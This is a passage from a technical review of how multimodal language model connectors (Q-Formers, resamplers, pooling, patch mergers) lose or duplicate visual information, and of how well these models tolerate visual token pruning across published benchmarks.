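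The average loss on COCO test images was 0.087 for LLaVA, 0.796 for Idefics2 and 1.069 for Qwen2.5-VL. Li and colleagues normalised the features by their mean and standard deviation. If the reported loss is an average over the numbers in each feature, a network that ignored the tokens and always output the mean would score about 1. On that reading, LLaVA's tokens retain nearly all the variation in the features, Idefics2's retain about a fifth, and Qwen2.5-VL's retain none. The last result is implausible for a model that can answer detailed questions about images. Qwen2.5-VL's loss was 1.069 on all five image collections, which suggests that the network failed to learn the task.

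A check on LLaVA supports this. Given LLaVA's tokens, a transformer with 40 million parameters had a loss of 0.237 on VizWiz photographs, more than four times the small MLP's 0.050. Some of the gap between LLaVA and the two compressive models therefore probably comes from the type of network used for rebuilding. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate information the connector lost from information the network failed to extract, so the figure for Idefics2 is best read as an upper limit on what its connector lost.

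They also compared the loss with the models' mistakes. For part of VizWiz, annotators marked the region of each photograph that contains the answer. LLaVA tended to be less accurate when loss was higher inside that region, and more accurate when loss was higher elsewhere. Idefics2 tended to be less accurate when loss was higher in either area, and Qwen2.5-VL showed no clear relation. In one example, a user asked for the fifth number in a photograph and LLaVA answered "18". The correct digit was an 8, and several of its patches were among the ten that the network rebuilt worst.

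Caption scores were also lower for images with higher loss. Li and colleagues scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people. Idefics2 scored 40.8 on the quarter of COCO images with the highest loss and 66.1 on the quarter with the lowest. For LLaVA, the scores were 74.0 and 87.0.

These results don't prove that lost features caused the errors, because a blurred or cluttered photograph is harder to rebuild and describe whatever the connector does. The difference in loss between the answer region and the rest of the image in LLaVA is more persuasive, since a difficult photograph would tend to raise the loss in both. But LLaVA's connector is the only one of the three that doesn't compress.

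More recently, *ResVision* (2026) traced fine patterns through Qwen 3.8-Flash-Next and found them weaker, harder to recover with a linear model and harder to tell apart in the final visual tokens than in the first projection of the patches. The comparison spans the whole vision encoder as well as the connector, so the connector may be responsible for only part of the lost detail.

### DeCo and "double abstraction"

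Yao and colleagues looked for both loss and repetition in *DeCo* (2024), the study that traced a Q-Former's queries back to image patches. Their method, R-GAE, builds a relevance map from attention weights and gradients. It starts from an identity matrix R, in which each token is relevant only to itself. At each layer, it multiplies every attention weight by its gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in that weight would affect a chosen output word. It sets negative products to zero and averages the rest over the attention heads. The result, Ā, updates the map:

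R ← R + Ā·R.

Running this through the language model gives the relevance of each query token to the word, and running it through the Q-Former gives the relevance of each patch to each query. Multiplying the two maps links the word to the patches:

R(word→patch) = R(word→query) · R(query→patch).

In an example with two queries and three patches, suppose a word's relevance to the queries is (0.8, 0.2), and the queries' relevance to the patches is (0.1, 0.9, 0) and (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Multiplying these gives the word's relevance to the patches, (0.22, 0.76, 0.02). The word depends mainly on the second patch, through the first query. Yao and colleagues average such maps over all the words of a reference description, which may differ from the one the model would have written.

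The maps compared here come from models that differ only in the connector. One photograph shows several remote controls, and its description mentions one with purple and red buttons. With a one-to-one projector, the map highlighted the correct remote. With the 64-query Q-Former, two queries were nearly identical, both centred on the same panel of one remote. No query's map covered the coloured buttons, and the description's map fell on the wrong patches. In another photograph, the Q-Former missed a boy's red and white tennis shoes. In a third, one query correctly picked out an orange pickup truck in traffic.

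Yao and colleagues call the underlying problem "double abstraction". The Q-Former first turns patches into a limited set of concepts, such as objects and their attributes, and the language model then extracts what it needs for the text from those concepts. The language model can't use anything the Q-Former drops, and training the Q-Former to choose well takes extra data. Since a language model can find the relevant regions directly from patch features, Yao and colleagues argue that a connector should only shorten the sequence and leave the abstraction to the language model.

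The argument is strongest for a Q-Former that doesn't receive the question, because the information it keeps can't depend on what the user asks. InstructBLIP's connector partly avoids this problem by taking the instruction as input. The distinction between patches and concepts is also less sharp than the argument implies, because the vision encoder mixes information between patches before they reach the connector.

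A more basic weakness of the maps as evidence of duplication is that they show where a token's content came from, while only a comparison of the output vectors can establish that two tokens are duplicates. Two queries with the same map could output quite different vectors, because R-GAE averages over attention heads and one query may collect colour through one head while the other collects shape through another. Two queries that read different patches of sky have different maps but may still output nearly the same vector. Yao and colleagues also identified the repetition by looking at only a few images and report no similarity score.

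### Average pooling compared with learned queries

Yao and colleagues tested their argument by replacing the Q-Former with average pooling, which shrinks the 24 × 24 grid of features to 12 × 12, followed by a small MLP that processes the 144 results. They trained every version on LLaVA-1.5's data, 558,000 image-text pairs followed by 665,000 instruction examples. In the second stage they used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the language model's original weights unchanged. The Q-Former had two layers and started from BLIP-2's weights.

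With 144 tokens each, pooling scored 43.4 on RefCOCO and the Q-Former scored 15.1. On six other tests of spatial understanding, pooling averaged 56.0 and the Q-Former 40.9, while a one-to-one projector with 576 tokens averaged 56.4. The Q-Former scored slightly higher than pooling on VizWiz, 51.2 to 49.7.

Two studies make the Q-Former's poor results look less typical of learned queries. *A More Word-like Image Tokenization for MLLMs* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares a resampler with average pooling at 64 tokens. *MS-Resampler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a resampler at 144 tokens whose queries can draw on nearly the whole image. The table gives scores on GQA and on VQAv2, a large set of general questions about photographs.

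| Study | Connector | Visual tokens | VQAv2 | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeCo* | one-to-one | 576 | 74.9 | 56.5 |
| | average pooling | 144 | 74.0 | 54.1 |
| | Q-Former | 144 | 65.6 | 48.6 |
| Lee and colleagues | one-to-one | 576 | 78.5 | 62.0 |
| | average pooling | 64 | 72.6 | 58.8 |
| | resampler | 64 | 74.1 | 57.7 |
| *MS-Resampler* | one-to-one | 576 | 78.5 | 62.0 |
| | resampler, widest window | 144 | 77.1 | 60.9 |

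On VQAv2, the Q-Former in *DeCo* kept 88% of the one-to-one projector's score, while the resampler in *MS-Resampler* kept 98% with the same number of tokens and the same training data. The experiments also differ in that *MS-Resampler* updated the whole language model and assigned its queries positions in the image, with a mild bias toward nearby patches. Still, the results show that learned queries don't always lose as much as they did in *DeCo*.

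*MS-Resampler* argues that queries attending to the whole image dilute local evidence such as small text, but its experiments show only a small effect. On TextVQA, which requires reading text in photographs, the narrowest window scored 57.1 and the widest 56.5.

At 64 tokens, pooling and the resampler perform about equally in the comparison by Lee and colleagues. This fits a limit that Yao and colleagues acknowledge: as compression increases, pooling averages over larger blocks and erases fine detail. They also restrict their claim to modest training budgets and expect the choice of connector to matter little when data and computing power are plentiful. Qwen-VL, whose resampler locates objects well, was pretrained on 1.4 billion examples. Other studies disagree about how much connectors matter. *LLaVA-UHD v4* contrasts Honeybee, which credited large gains to connectors that preserve local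 structure, with MM1, which found the effect of connector design almost negligible compared with that of image resolution and token count.

### Measuring duplication directly

The clearest similarity measurements are for LLaVA. Lee and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.38 between visual tokens from the same image after the one-to-one projector, compared with 0.04 between text tokens. Wen, Lee and Choi (2026), in *Centering before Pruning*, found 0.37 for LLaVA-1.5-7B on 1,000 COCO images. They also found that 5.3% of all pairs were near-duplicates (similarity above 0.99). With 576 tokens, that is about 8,800 pairs per image, as many as a single group of 133 nearly identical tokens would produce.

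Average cosine similarity is a poor measure of duplication because all the tokens of an image may share a common component. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but they point in opposite directions once their mean, (10, 0), is subtracted. When Wen and colleagues subtracted each image's mean token from its tokens, the share of token pairs with a similarity below −0.5 rose from zero to 32%. *Script* (2025) defends plain cosine similarity as a measure of redundancy because predictable regions of an image have similar neighbouring tokens. The two findings are compatible because a similarity near 1 identifies near-copies, while a moderate one is little evidence either way.

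A common component causes extra trouble after compression. Suppose tokens of equal length have an average similarity of s, and that apart from their common component they vary independently. If a connector replaces each group of m tokens with its mean, the expected similarity between the new tokens is roughly

s / (s + (1 − s)/m).

If the differences between tokens were independent, averaging groups of four would raise the tokens' raw similarity from 0.37 to 0.70, and averaging groups of nine would raise it to 0.84, because averaging cancels some of what distinguishes the tokens but keeps what they share. The increase would be smaller for real images, where neighbouring patches resemble each other, but high raw similarity among pooled tokens could still come from lost detail as easily as from repeated content.

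Effective rank offers another way to measure repetition, by estimating how many independent directions a set of tokens uses. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) applies it to features inside the vision encoder. With the tokens as the rows of a matrix that has singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, let p_i = σ_i² / Σσ_j². Then

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i).

The effective rank of 64 tokens ranges from 1, when they are identical, to 64, when they are perpendicular and of equal length. A strong common component also lowers it, so it makes sense to subtract the mean first.

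Published figures of either kind for the output of a Q-Former or perceiver resampler are hard to find, even in work from 2025 and 2026. The closest evidence is indirect. *Hyperbolic Learning with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) trained a 32-query Q-Former with a matching objective that, like BLIP-2's, uses only the query most similar to the text. The same query was the most similar for every input. This shows that the queries were used very unevenly, but the other 31 could still have differed from one another.

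*Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) compresses image features into 32 tokens for image generation. Setting each token to zero in turn showed that most affected one compact region of the reconstructed image, though some spatial redundancy remained. With only 16 tokens, most covered whole horizontal stripes. Learned tokens can evidently represent different parts of an image, but this model was trained to reconstruct the features, and a Q-Former isn't.

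Video adds repetition between frames. *FrameFusion* (2025) measured an average similarity of 0.62 between tokens at the same position in adjacent frames and 0.28 between other pairs, in a model with 210 tokens per frame. A connector that processes each frame separately can't remove this repetition, however strongly it compresses. *LLMC+* (2025) also found similar tokens within single frames of LLaVA-OneVision, which uses 196 tokens per frame. Its plot includes only the top 10% of similarities, so it doesn't show how common they are.

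Fan and colleagues found that more recent vision encoders produced notably more diverse visual tokens than the one in LLaVA-1.5. If a newer model with a compressive connector had fewer duplicates than LLaVA-1.5, its encoder could be the reason.

The evidence supports the view that a small set of tokens can still contain repetition. A connector can lose information and still produce overlapping tokens, because two tokens may encode the same part of the image while no token encodes another part. This seems to have happened with the photograph of the remote controls, where two queries covered the same panel and the button colours were lost. Deleting one of those two tokens might not change the model's answers, but the model still couldn't name the colours.

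## Pruning tokens that come from a Q-Former or resampler

When two query tokens cover the same part of an image, one may be safe to prune, but testing this requires deleting it and rerunning the benchmarks. Few researchers have done this for learned-query connectors. The published tests on images cover BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, Qwen-VL-Chat and MiniCPM-V 2.6, and their results differ widely. With half of the visual tokens removed, BLIP-2 lost 15% of its accuracy and Qwen-VL-Chat lost less than 1%.

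### BLIP-2 with fewer queries

In *CATP* (Cross-Attention Token Pruning), Liao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) deleted some of the 32 query tokens that the Q-Former passes to the language model in the OPT-2.7B version of BLIP-2. They targeted the language model's input because that model holds 87% of BLIP-2's parameters. The method needs no training. It ranks the query tokens using attention weights that the Q-Former has already computed, and prunes them before the language model's first layer.

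Adding up each query's weights over all patches would be useless, because the softmax makes every query's weights sum to 1. CATP therefore compares the queries one patch at a time. For each patch, it ranks the queries by the weight they place on that patch and gives the query in nth place

L₀ − n points,

where L₀ is the total number of queries. With 32 queries, the first receives 31 points and the last receives none. CATP repeats this for every head in the Q-Former's six cross-attention layers, adds up the points and deletes the queries with the lowest totals.

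An invented example with three queries and three patches shows the effect.

| | Weight on patch 1 | Weight on patch 2 | Weight on patch 3 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 |
| Query B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 |
| Query C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 |

CATP would delete query A first, although A has the largest single weight in the table. The rule favours queries that spread their attention over many patches, so it can discard one that concentrates on a small detail.

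Liao and colleagues tested the method on a 10% sample of the VQA question set. One baseline keeps the queries whose vectors have the largest L2 norm. Another keeps those that receive the most self-attention, a rule taken from SpAtten, a pruning method for text models. Without pruning, BLIP-2 answered 52.14% of the questions correctly.

| Selection rule | 16 queries kept | 8 kept | 4 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
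| CATP, first cross-attention layer only | 44.17% | 35.44% | 30.17% |
| CATP, all six layers | 41.14% | 31.15% | 23.27% |
| CATP, all six layers, weighted patches | 41.90% | 33.33% | 29.30% |
| Self-attention | 44.22% | 7.29% | 1.92% |
| L2 norm | 9.50% | 4.75% | 8.91% |

The best version of CATP retained 84.7%, 68.0% and 57.9% of the unpruned accuracy. It did no better than the self-attention rule with 16 queries, but outperformed it with fewer. The weighted version gives more influence to patches that receive more attention in the vision encoder's last layer, and this weighting helped most when few queries remained. Liao and colleagues also ran the vote on one cross-attention layer at a time. Using the first or last layer selected better queries than using a middle one, with up to 3.2 times the accuracy when eight queries remained.

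The abstract claims accuracy up to 12.1 times higher than existing methods. That factor is 23.27% divided by 1.92%, so it mostly reflects how badly the self-attention rule did with four queries. Many VQA questions have a yes-or-no answer, so a model that always answered "yes" would score far above 1.92%. Missing visual content therefore can't fully explain the low score, and the deletion may have disrupted how the model phrases its answers. The L2-norm rule even scored higher with four queries than with eight.

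Liao and colleagues don't compare CATP with random deletion, so we can't tell how much its ranking contributes. They also don't test the model without the image, so it isn't clear how much of the 30.17% with four queries depends on seeing the picture.

LLaVA offers a rough comparison. Chen and colleagues deleted random visual tokens from LLaVA-1.5-7B before they reached the language model, the same point where CATP prunes. On A-OKVQA, the model kept 98.2% of its accuracy with half of its tokens removed, 94.9% with 75% removed and 87.1% with 90% removed. BLIP-2 lost much more, even though the tokens to remove were chosen deliberately. However, the comparison favours LLaVA because A-OKVQA is multiple choice, so guessing earns some points. LLaVA lost more on captioning, where its Nocaps score fell from 99.8 to 27.2 with 75% of the tokens removed and to 7.0 with 90% removed.

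BLIP-2's attention maps may explain its steep losses. *Slot-VLM* (2024) plots the Q-Former's attention for all 32 queries and 12 heads on two images. A single query attended to different regions in different heads, and within one head a few queries usually took in most of the information. The paper found no obvious evidence that the queries had learned to separate content by meaning. If a query combines material from several regions, deleting it can damage several parts of the representation. Two images are too few to establish this explanation.

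Merging similar tokens, as *CrossGET* (2023) does, may lose less information than deleting them. With merging in both the vision encoder and the Q-Former, BLIP-2 with OPT-6.7B scored 143.1 CIDEr on COCO captions. *CrossGET* also discusses merging inside the language model, which preserves more information because the model sees all the queries first, but it favors merging in the Q-Former because that shortens the language model's input. Since tokens were merged at two stages, the caption score doesn't show how many of the 32 queries are dispensable.

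Pruning BLIP-2's visual tokens also brings little benefit. Deleting half of them shortens the input by only 16 positions, compared with 288 in LLaVA-1.5. Liao and colleagues report no timings.

### FastV on InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL-Chat

Chen and colleagues tested their attention-based method, FastV, on two models with learned queries, including InstructBLIP-Vicuna-13B, which has the same Q-Former design as BLIP-2 and 32 output tokens. When FastV removed half of these tokens after the language model's second layer, InstructBLIP kept 96.4% of its performance, averaged over five benchmarks, compared with 100.5% for LLaVA-1.5-13B. InstructBLIP's score on AI2 Diagram, which has questions about school science diagrams, fell from 45.46 to 43.12, while its ScienceQA score barely changed. Removing the tokens after layer 5 instead raised InstructBLIP's average to 99.1%.

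Chen and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to the Q-Former, which reduces the number of image tokens from the start, directly losing information. They didn't test this, for example by varying the number of queries. Later pruning also helps LLaVA, so the improvement in InstructBLIP isn't specific evidence for the Q-Former explanation. With 90% of the tokens removed, LLaVA-1.5-7B's average score was 55.2 when FastV pruned after layer 2 and 63.1 when it pruned after layer 5.

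InstructBLIP lost only 3.6%, compared with BLIP-2's 15%, although both models kept 16 of 32 tokens. FastV leaves all 32 in place for two layers, so information from them can reach the text tokens before pruning. InstructBLIP's Q-Former also receives the question, so its queries may already focus on the relevant content. Most of the five benchmarks offer a choice of answers, which limits how far a score can fall.

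Qwen-VL-Chat, the conversational version of Qwen-VL (2023), has a resampler that outputs 256 tokens. Chen and colleagues tested it on Nocaps, Flickr30k (another captioning set), A-OKVQA and MMMU. The table gives relative performance, calculated from their scores, with the number of tokens left after layer 2 in brackets.

| Tokens removed | Qwen-VL-Chat | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
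| 50% | 99.3% (128) | 99.6% (288) | 100.1% (288) |
| 75% | 96.4% (64) | 96.7% (144) | 100.1% (144) |
| 90% | 90.1% (26) | 82.1% (58) | 90.4% (58) |

Qwen-VL-Chat tolerated pruning about as well as the LLaVA model of similar size at reductions of up to 75%, and better at 90%. It was also ahead at similar token counts, with 96.4% on 64 tokens compared with 82.1% on 58 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Qwen-VL-Chat's learned-query connector had already compressed 1,024 patch features into 256 tokens, and most of those tokens were still dispensable on these tests.

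The difference at 90% can't be attributed to the resampler, because the two LLaVA models are also eight points apart despite having the same type of connector and the same number of tokens. The choice of benchmarks makes every model in the table look better, because MMMU scores hardly change with pruning, which raises the averages, and none of the four tests focuses on reading text.

### MiniCPM-V 2.6 on images

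MiniCPM-V 2.6 lost more performance. Wen and colleagues, who proposed the duplication-based method DART, tested DART and FastV on it. With DART, the model kept 92.9%, 88.6% and 76.1% of its performance at token reductions of 66.7%, 77.8% and 88.9%. With FastV, it kept 89.0%, 83.4% and 68.4% at the same reductions.

Reading suffered most. On TextVQA, the unpruned model scored 78.5.

| Tokens removed | TextVQA with DART | TextVQA with FastV |
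|---|---|---|
| 66.7% | 70.9 | 67.1 |
| 77.8% | 65.7 | 54.9 |
| 88.9% | 51.9 | 33.4 |

Object recognition also declined sharply. Removing 88.9% of the tokens lowered the POPE score from 83.2 to 58.0 with DART and to 56.9 with FastV. The score combines precision and recall, and half of POPE's questions have the answer "yes", so a model that always said "yes" would score about 67. Scores below that suggest that the pruned model often missed objects that were in the picture.

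These averages are not directly comparable with LLaVA's, because Wen and colleagues average ten benchmarks for LLaVA-1.5-7B and only seven for MiniCPM-V 2.6. The seven shared benchmarks are GQA, MMBench in English and Chinese, MME, POPE, ScienceQA and TextVQA. The next table shows LLaVA's averages recalculated on those seven. The MiniCPM-V figures are the published ones, though recalculating them for FastV gives values up to 0.4 points higher.

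| Tokens removed | DART, LLaVA | DART, MiniCPM-V | FastV, LLaVA | FastV, MiniCPM-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66.7% | 98.4% | 92.9% | 89.6% | 89.0% |
| 77.8% | 97.1% | 88.6% | 83.8% | 83.4% |
| 88.9% | 92.9% | 76.1% | 74.1% | 68.4% |

With DART, MiniCPM-V is 5.5 points behind LLaVA at the mildest setting and 16.8 points behind at the most severe. With FastV, the two models are within a point of each other until the most severe setting, where the gap is 5.7 points. TextVQA accounts for that whole gap, since both models keep about 73% of their performance on the other six tests. Leaving out TextVQA makes little difference with DART, where LLaVA keeps 92.8% on those six tests and MiniCPM-V keeps 77.8%.

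The resampler's tokens appear nearly as redundant as LLaVA's when pruned with FastV, and far less redundant when pruned with DART. But FastV is a poor measure of LLaVA's redundancy, because it did worse than random deletion when removing 88.9% of that model's visual tokens. It may give the two models similar scores because it removes useful tokens from LLaVA while keeping redundant ones. Wen and colleagues don't report results for random deletion on MiniCPM-V, which would have provided a baseline that doesn't depend on either method's ranking.

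Relative performance also doesn't show that MiniCPM-V reads much better than LLaVA-1.5, which scores only 58.2 on TextVQA with all of its tokens. MiniCPM-V still scored 65.7 after DART removed 77.8% of its tokens. It fell behind only at 88.9%, scoring 51.9 against 54.4 for the equally pruned LLaVA. MiniCPM-V can answer questions about small print that LLaVA gets wrong at any token count. Pruning can't lower LLaVA's score on those questions, so they may account for some of MiniCPM-V's larger loss.

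### MiniCPM-V 2.6 on video

The same model tolerates pruning well on video. *FrameFusion* tested MiniCPM-V 2.6 on 64 frames per video, keeping an average of 30% of the original tokens across the language model's layers. The method merges similar tokens from the same position in adjacent frames, then removes the remaining tokens that receive little attention. The scores below are averages over nine tests from five benchmarks.

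| Model | All tokens | FastV, 30% | FrameFusion, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 59.3 | 54.8 | 59.7 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 65.9 | 57.9 | 64.8 |

Under both methods, MiniCPM-V lost a smaller share of its score than LLaVA-Video. The slight gain with FrameFusion is probably not a real improvement. It comes from tests in which the model must find an image or caption inserted into a video, and from open-ended questions in the NExT-QA benchmark. The score on those questions rose from 13.8 to 16.3, but StreamingLLM, which severely lowered most other scores, raised it to 23.2.

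This tolerance probably reflects repetition between frames. *FrameFusion* gives a rough measure of that repetition because it sets its merging threshold near the median similarity between matching tokens in adjacent frames. The threshold is 0.7 for MiniCPM-V and 0.6 for LLaVA-Video. In MiniCPM-V, matching tokens are the outputs of the same query for two successive frames. When little changes between frames, the query evidently extracts much the same content from each.

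These results provide little evidence about redundancy within a single image, but the similarity maps in *FrameFusion* are relevant. They show additional high similarity among tokens from the same frame in MiniCPM-V, which *FrameFusion* lists as a difference from LLaVA-Video. The paper doesn't quantify this difference, and the maps show raw similarity, which doesn't prove that the tokens duplicate each other.

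### Does each token carry more information?

In their discussion of DART's limitations, Wen and colleagues suggest that MiniCPM-V has larger losses because each of its tokens condenses many patch features, so deleting one removes more of the image. They did not test this explanation.

The account is plausible and fits the DART results and the collapse in reading performance, but other results fit less well. Qwen-VL-Chat's tokens each condense four patch features on average, yet under FastV they were no harder to prune than LLaVA's. The tokens within each MiniCPM-V frame are also similar to one another, which would be unexpected if the resampler used its limited number of tokens efficiently.

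Under a density account, losses should depend on total compression, measured from the patch features. The next table therefore gives the number of patch features per remaining token. For FastV and DART, the counts apply after layer 2.

| Model | Method and tests | Tokens kept | Features per kept token | Relative performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | DART, seven benchmarks | 64 of 576 | 9 | 92.9% |
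| BLIP-2 | CATP, VQA | 16 of 32 | 16 | 84.7% |
| InstructBLIP-13B | FastV, five benchmarks | 16 of 32 | 16 | 96.4% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | FastV, four benchmarks | 64 of 256 | 16 | 96.4% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | FastV, four benchmarks | 26 of 256 | 40 | 90.1% |
| BLIP-2 | CATP, VQA | 4 of 32 | 64 | 57.9% |

Losses grow with compression within each model, as almost any explanation would predict, but the pattern is weak across models. At 16 features per token, results range from 84.7% to 96.4%, and Qwen-VL-Chat at 40 features per token does better than BLIP-2 at 16. The tests and selection rules differ too much to isolate the effect of density.

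Wen and colleagues don't give a token count for MiniCPM-V 2.6, so placing it in this table requires an assumption. Other MiniCPM-V models turn the 1,024 features of each slice into 64 or 96 tokens. If version 2.6 does the same, a reduction of 88.9% leaves between 7 and 11 tokens per slice, or one for every 96 to 144 features. That would be at least ten times the total compression of LLaVA in the same experiment, which makes keeping 76.1% of performance look less like a failure.

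The comparison can reverse if we count the tokens left after pruning. Under the same assumption, MiniCPM-V would keep 71 to 107 tokens for an image that fills ten slices, more than LLaVA's 64, but only 7 to 11 for a small image that fits in one slice. Its disadvantage therefore depends on image size, and the published averages don't separate large images from small ones.

DART's settings might also suit small images poorly. The method keeps all eight of its pivots, even if they resemble each other. In a separate test of pivot choice, Wen and colleagues took four pivots from the image and four from the text. With the same split and only seven visual tokens left, four of the seven would be pivots. Wen and colleagues found on LLaVA that too many pivots reduce performance. Some of the loss on MiniCPM-V could therefore come from a setting that suits longer inputs, although they don't report trying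 other values on that model.

To test the density account directly, researchers could train two models with the same data, encoder and language model, but give one a one-to-one projector and the other a resampler. Deleting random tokens from both would then show whether losing tokens hurts performance more in the resampler model. Random deletion avoids having to choose a ranking method, which might favour one connector.

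### Models without a pruning test

Idefics2 would be a useful case because its resampler produces 64 tokens from 729 features, but there appears to be no published pruning test on it. Laurençon and colleagues compared 64 and 128 tokens, but they trained a model for each count, so their results don't show what happens when a trained model loses half its tokens.

Pruning tests on MiniCPM-V models newer than 2.6 are also hard to find. *Fewer Tokens, More Self-Teaching* (2026) compares against MiniCPM-V 4.5 only with all of its tokens, and prunes tokens in Qwen3.5-4B. *How Much Can We Prune?* (2026) calls LLaVA an older architecture that no longer represents current models, and tests Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 instead.

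Some pruning methods can't run on learned queries. *FrameFusion* does not test PruMerge, which selects and merges tokens at the vision encoder's output, on MiniCPM-V because the two are incompatible. Methods that score tokens inside the language model, such as FastV and DART, can run on learned queries because they need only the token sequence, not a link between each token and an image patch.

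## Pruning tokens that come from pixel shuffle or a patch merger

Merged tokens keep their places on the image grid, so nearly any pruning method can run on them. Researchers have tested pruning on merged tokens far more often than on the tokens of learned-query connectors. The tests use Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL, InternVL3 and InternVL3.5. All merge 2 × 2 blocks, so pruning starts with a quarter of the tokens that a one-to-one projector would produce.

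### Qwen2-VL under FastV and DART

Wen and colleagues tested Qwen2-VL-7B on the same seven benchmarks as MiniCPM-V 2.6. The table shows its relative performance alongside LLaVA-1.5-7B's, both averaged over those seven benchmarks.

| Tokens removed | FastV, LLaVA-1.5 | FastV, Qwen2-VL | DART, LLaVA-1.5 | DART, Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66.7% | 89.6% | 94.0% | 98.4% | 97.0% |
| 77.8% | 83.8% | 91.0% | 97.1% | 94.3% |
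| 88.9% | 74.1% | 84.0% | 92.9% | 87.5% |

Pruning with FastV lowers Qwen2-VL's scores much less than LLaVA's. If removing a merged token did more harm because it represents four patches, Qwen2-VL should lose more than LLaVA with any pruning method. The biggest difference is on the object test POPE. With 88.9% of the tokens removed, Qwen2-VL's score falls from 86.1 to 76.1, while LLaVA's drops to 48.0. Leaving POPE out narrows the gap between the averages from 9.9 points to about 6.

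Qwen2-VL may have done better on POPE because FastV selects tokens especially badly on LLaVA, where it did worse than random deletion. Keeping more tokens probably wasn't the reason. POPE uses COCO photographs, many of them 640 × 480 pixels. At that size Qwen2-VL produces about 390 tokens, and removing 88.9% leaves about 43, fewer than the 64 that LLaVA keeps.

With DART, the order reverses. Pruning two thirds of the tokens leaves Qwen2-VL 1.4 points behind LLaVA, and pruning eight ninths leaves it 5.4 points behind. Reading text in images accounts for part of the larger gap, since Qwen2-VL's TextVQA score drops from 82.1 to 61.8 at the highest reduction, though this is still above LLaVA's 58.2 with all of its tokens. On the other six tests, Qwen2-VL keeps 89.6% of its performance, compared with 92.8% for LLaVA.

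DART is the better method on both models, and its results suggest that merging removes only a small part of the redundancy. But Wen and colleagues don't report random deletion on Qwen2-VL, so we can't tell from their figures how much of either result depends on the selector.

### UniPruneBench: Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3

*Can Visual Input Be Compressed?* (Peng, Du and colleagues, 2025) includes random deletion. Its benchmark, UniPruneBench, tests ten pruning methods on LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 with the same evaluation toolkit and up to ten datasets per model. Image sizes are limited so that Qwen2.5-VL produces between 256 and 1,280 merged tokens per image.

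The table gives scores for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. OCRBench tests reading, and the average covers all ten datasets. Random deletion, FastV and DART prune tokens after the language model's second layer. DivPrune prunes before the first layer and keeps the set of tokens that differ most from one another.

| Test | Tokens removed | None removed | Random | FastV | DART | DivPrune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
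| Average | 66.7% | 64.1 | 57.6 | 57.8 | 57.8 | 60.0 |
| Average | 88.9% | 64.1 | 50.6 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 54.4 |
| OCRBench | 66.7% | 82.3 | 55.5 | 50.7 | 56.0 | 64.9 |
| OCRBench | 88.9% | 82.3 | 30.8 | 18.6 | 29.5 | 43.1 |

Randomly deleting two thirds of the tokens works almost as well as FastV and DART, which suggests that much of the performance survives pruning because the tokens are redundant, not because the methods select them cleverly. The exception is reading, since every method lowers the OCRBench score far more than the average score. Without OCRBench, random deletion keeps 93% of the average score. DivPrune beats the next best method on OCRBench by nine points at the milder setting, which shows that selection matters most where redundancy is lowest.

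The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL appears to fare worse. Its average score drops from 69.3 to 59.8 when DivPrune removes 66.7% of the visual tokens. Four of the ten datasets account for about half of that loss, and their scores drop suddenly at first but hardly change when pruning becomes more severe. Math-Vision, a set of competition mathematics problems, falls from 24.3 to 9.6 with two thirds of the tokens removed and to 9.0 with eight ninths removed. The other three are ScienceQA, MathVista and the instruction-following test MIA-Bench. If the model were running out of visual evidence, its scores would keep falling as more tokens were removed, so something besides the token count may differ between the pruned and unpruned runs. The smaller model's results show no such sudden drop and are easier to interpret.

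The published averages can't be compared across the three model families because each covers different tests. Five tests appear in all three: MME, the English MMBench, SEED-Bench-2-Plus (charts, maps and web pages), ScienceQA and POPE. The next table gives relative performance recalculated on those five. For LLaVA, Peng and colleagues report only one random baseline and don't state where in the model it deletes tokens. For the other two model families, the table uses random deletion after layer 2.

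| Tokens removed | Selector | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66.7% | random | 100.3% | 92.5% | 94.2% |
| | FastV | 95.5% | 93.6% | 93.4% |
| | DivPrune | 100.7% | 95.2% | 95.9% |
| 88.9% | random | 91.7% | 83.1% | 85.3% |
| | FastV | 79.0% | 70.2% | 89.5% |
| | DivPrune | 98.9% | 87.6% | 90.6% |

Randomly deleting two thirds of the tokens does not lower LLaVA's performance on these tests, but it lowers that of the two merging models by 6% to 8%. At the higher reduction, the merging models trail LLaVA by six to nine points under random deletion and by eight to eleven under DivPrune. They stay within about three points of each other except under FastV at 88.9%, where Qwen2.5-VL-3B's MME score falls from 77.0 to 20.6. Without MME, its average in that setting would be 81%.

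This comparison supports the density account better than the FastV results on Qwen2-VL do, because random deletion doesn't involve a ranking that could work better on one model than another. The merging models' tokens are less redundant than LLaVA's, but most of them are still unnecessary for general questions.

UniPruneBench also reports that InternVL3-8B finished MME in 469 seconds instead of 761 when DivPrune removed 88.9% of the tokens. Choosing the tokens took about a third of a second in total.

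### Shrinking the image instead

A user who wants fewer tokens from Qwen2-VL doesn't need a pruning method at all. The model accepts images of almost any size, so a smaller copy of the image produces a shorter sequence. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Using the Right Benchmark*, compared this with pruning on Qwen2-VL-7B. (They are a different team from the authors of CATP, the BLIP-2 pruning method.) To match a reduction ratio C, they divided the image's width and height by D, where

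1/D² = 1 − C.

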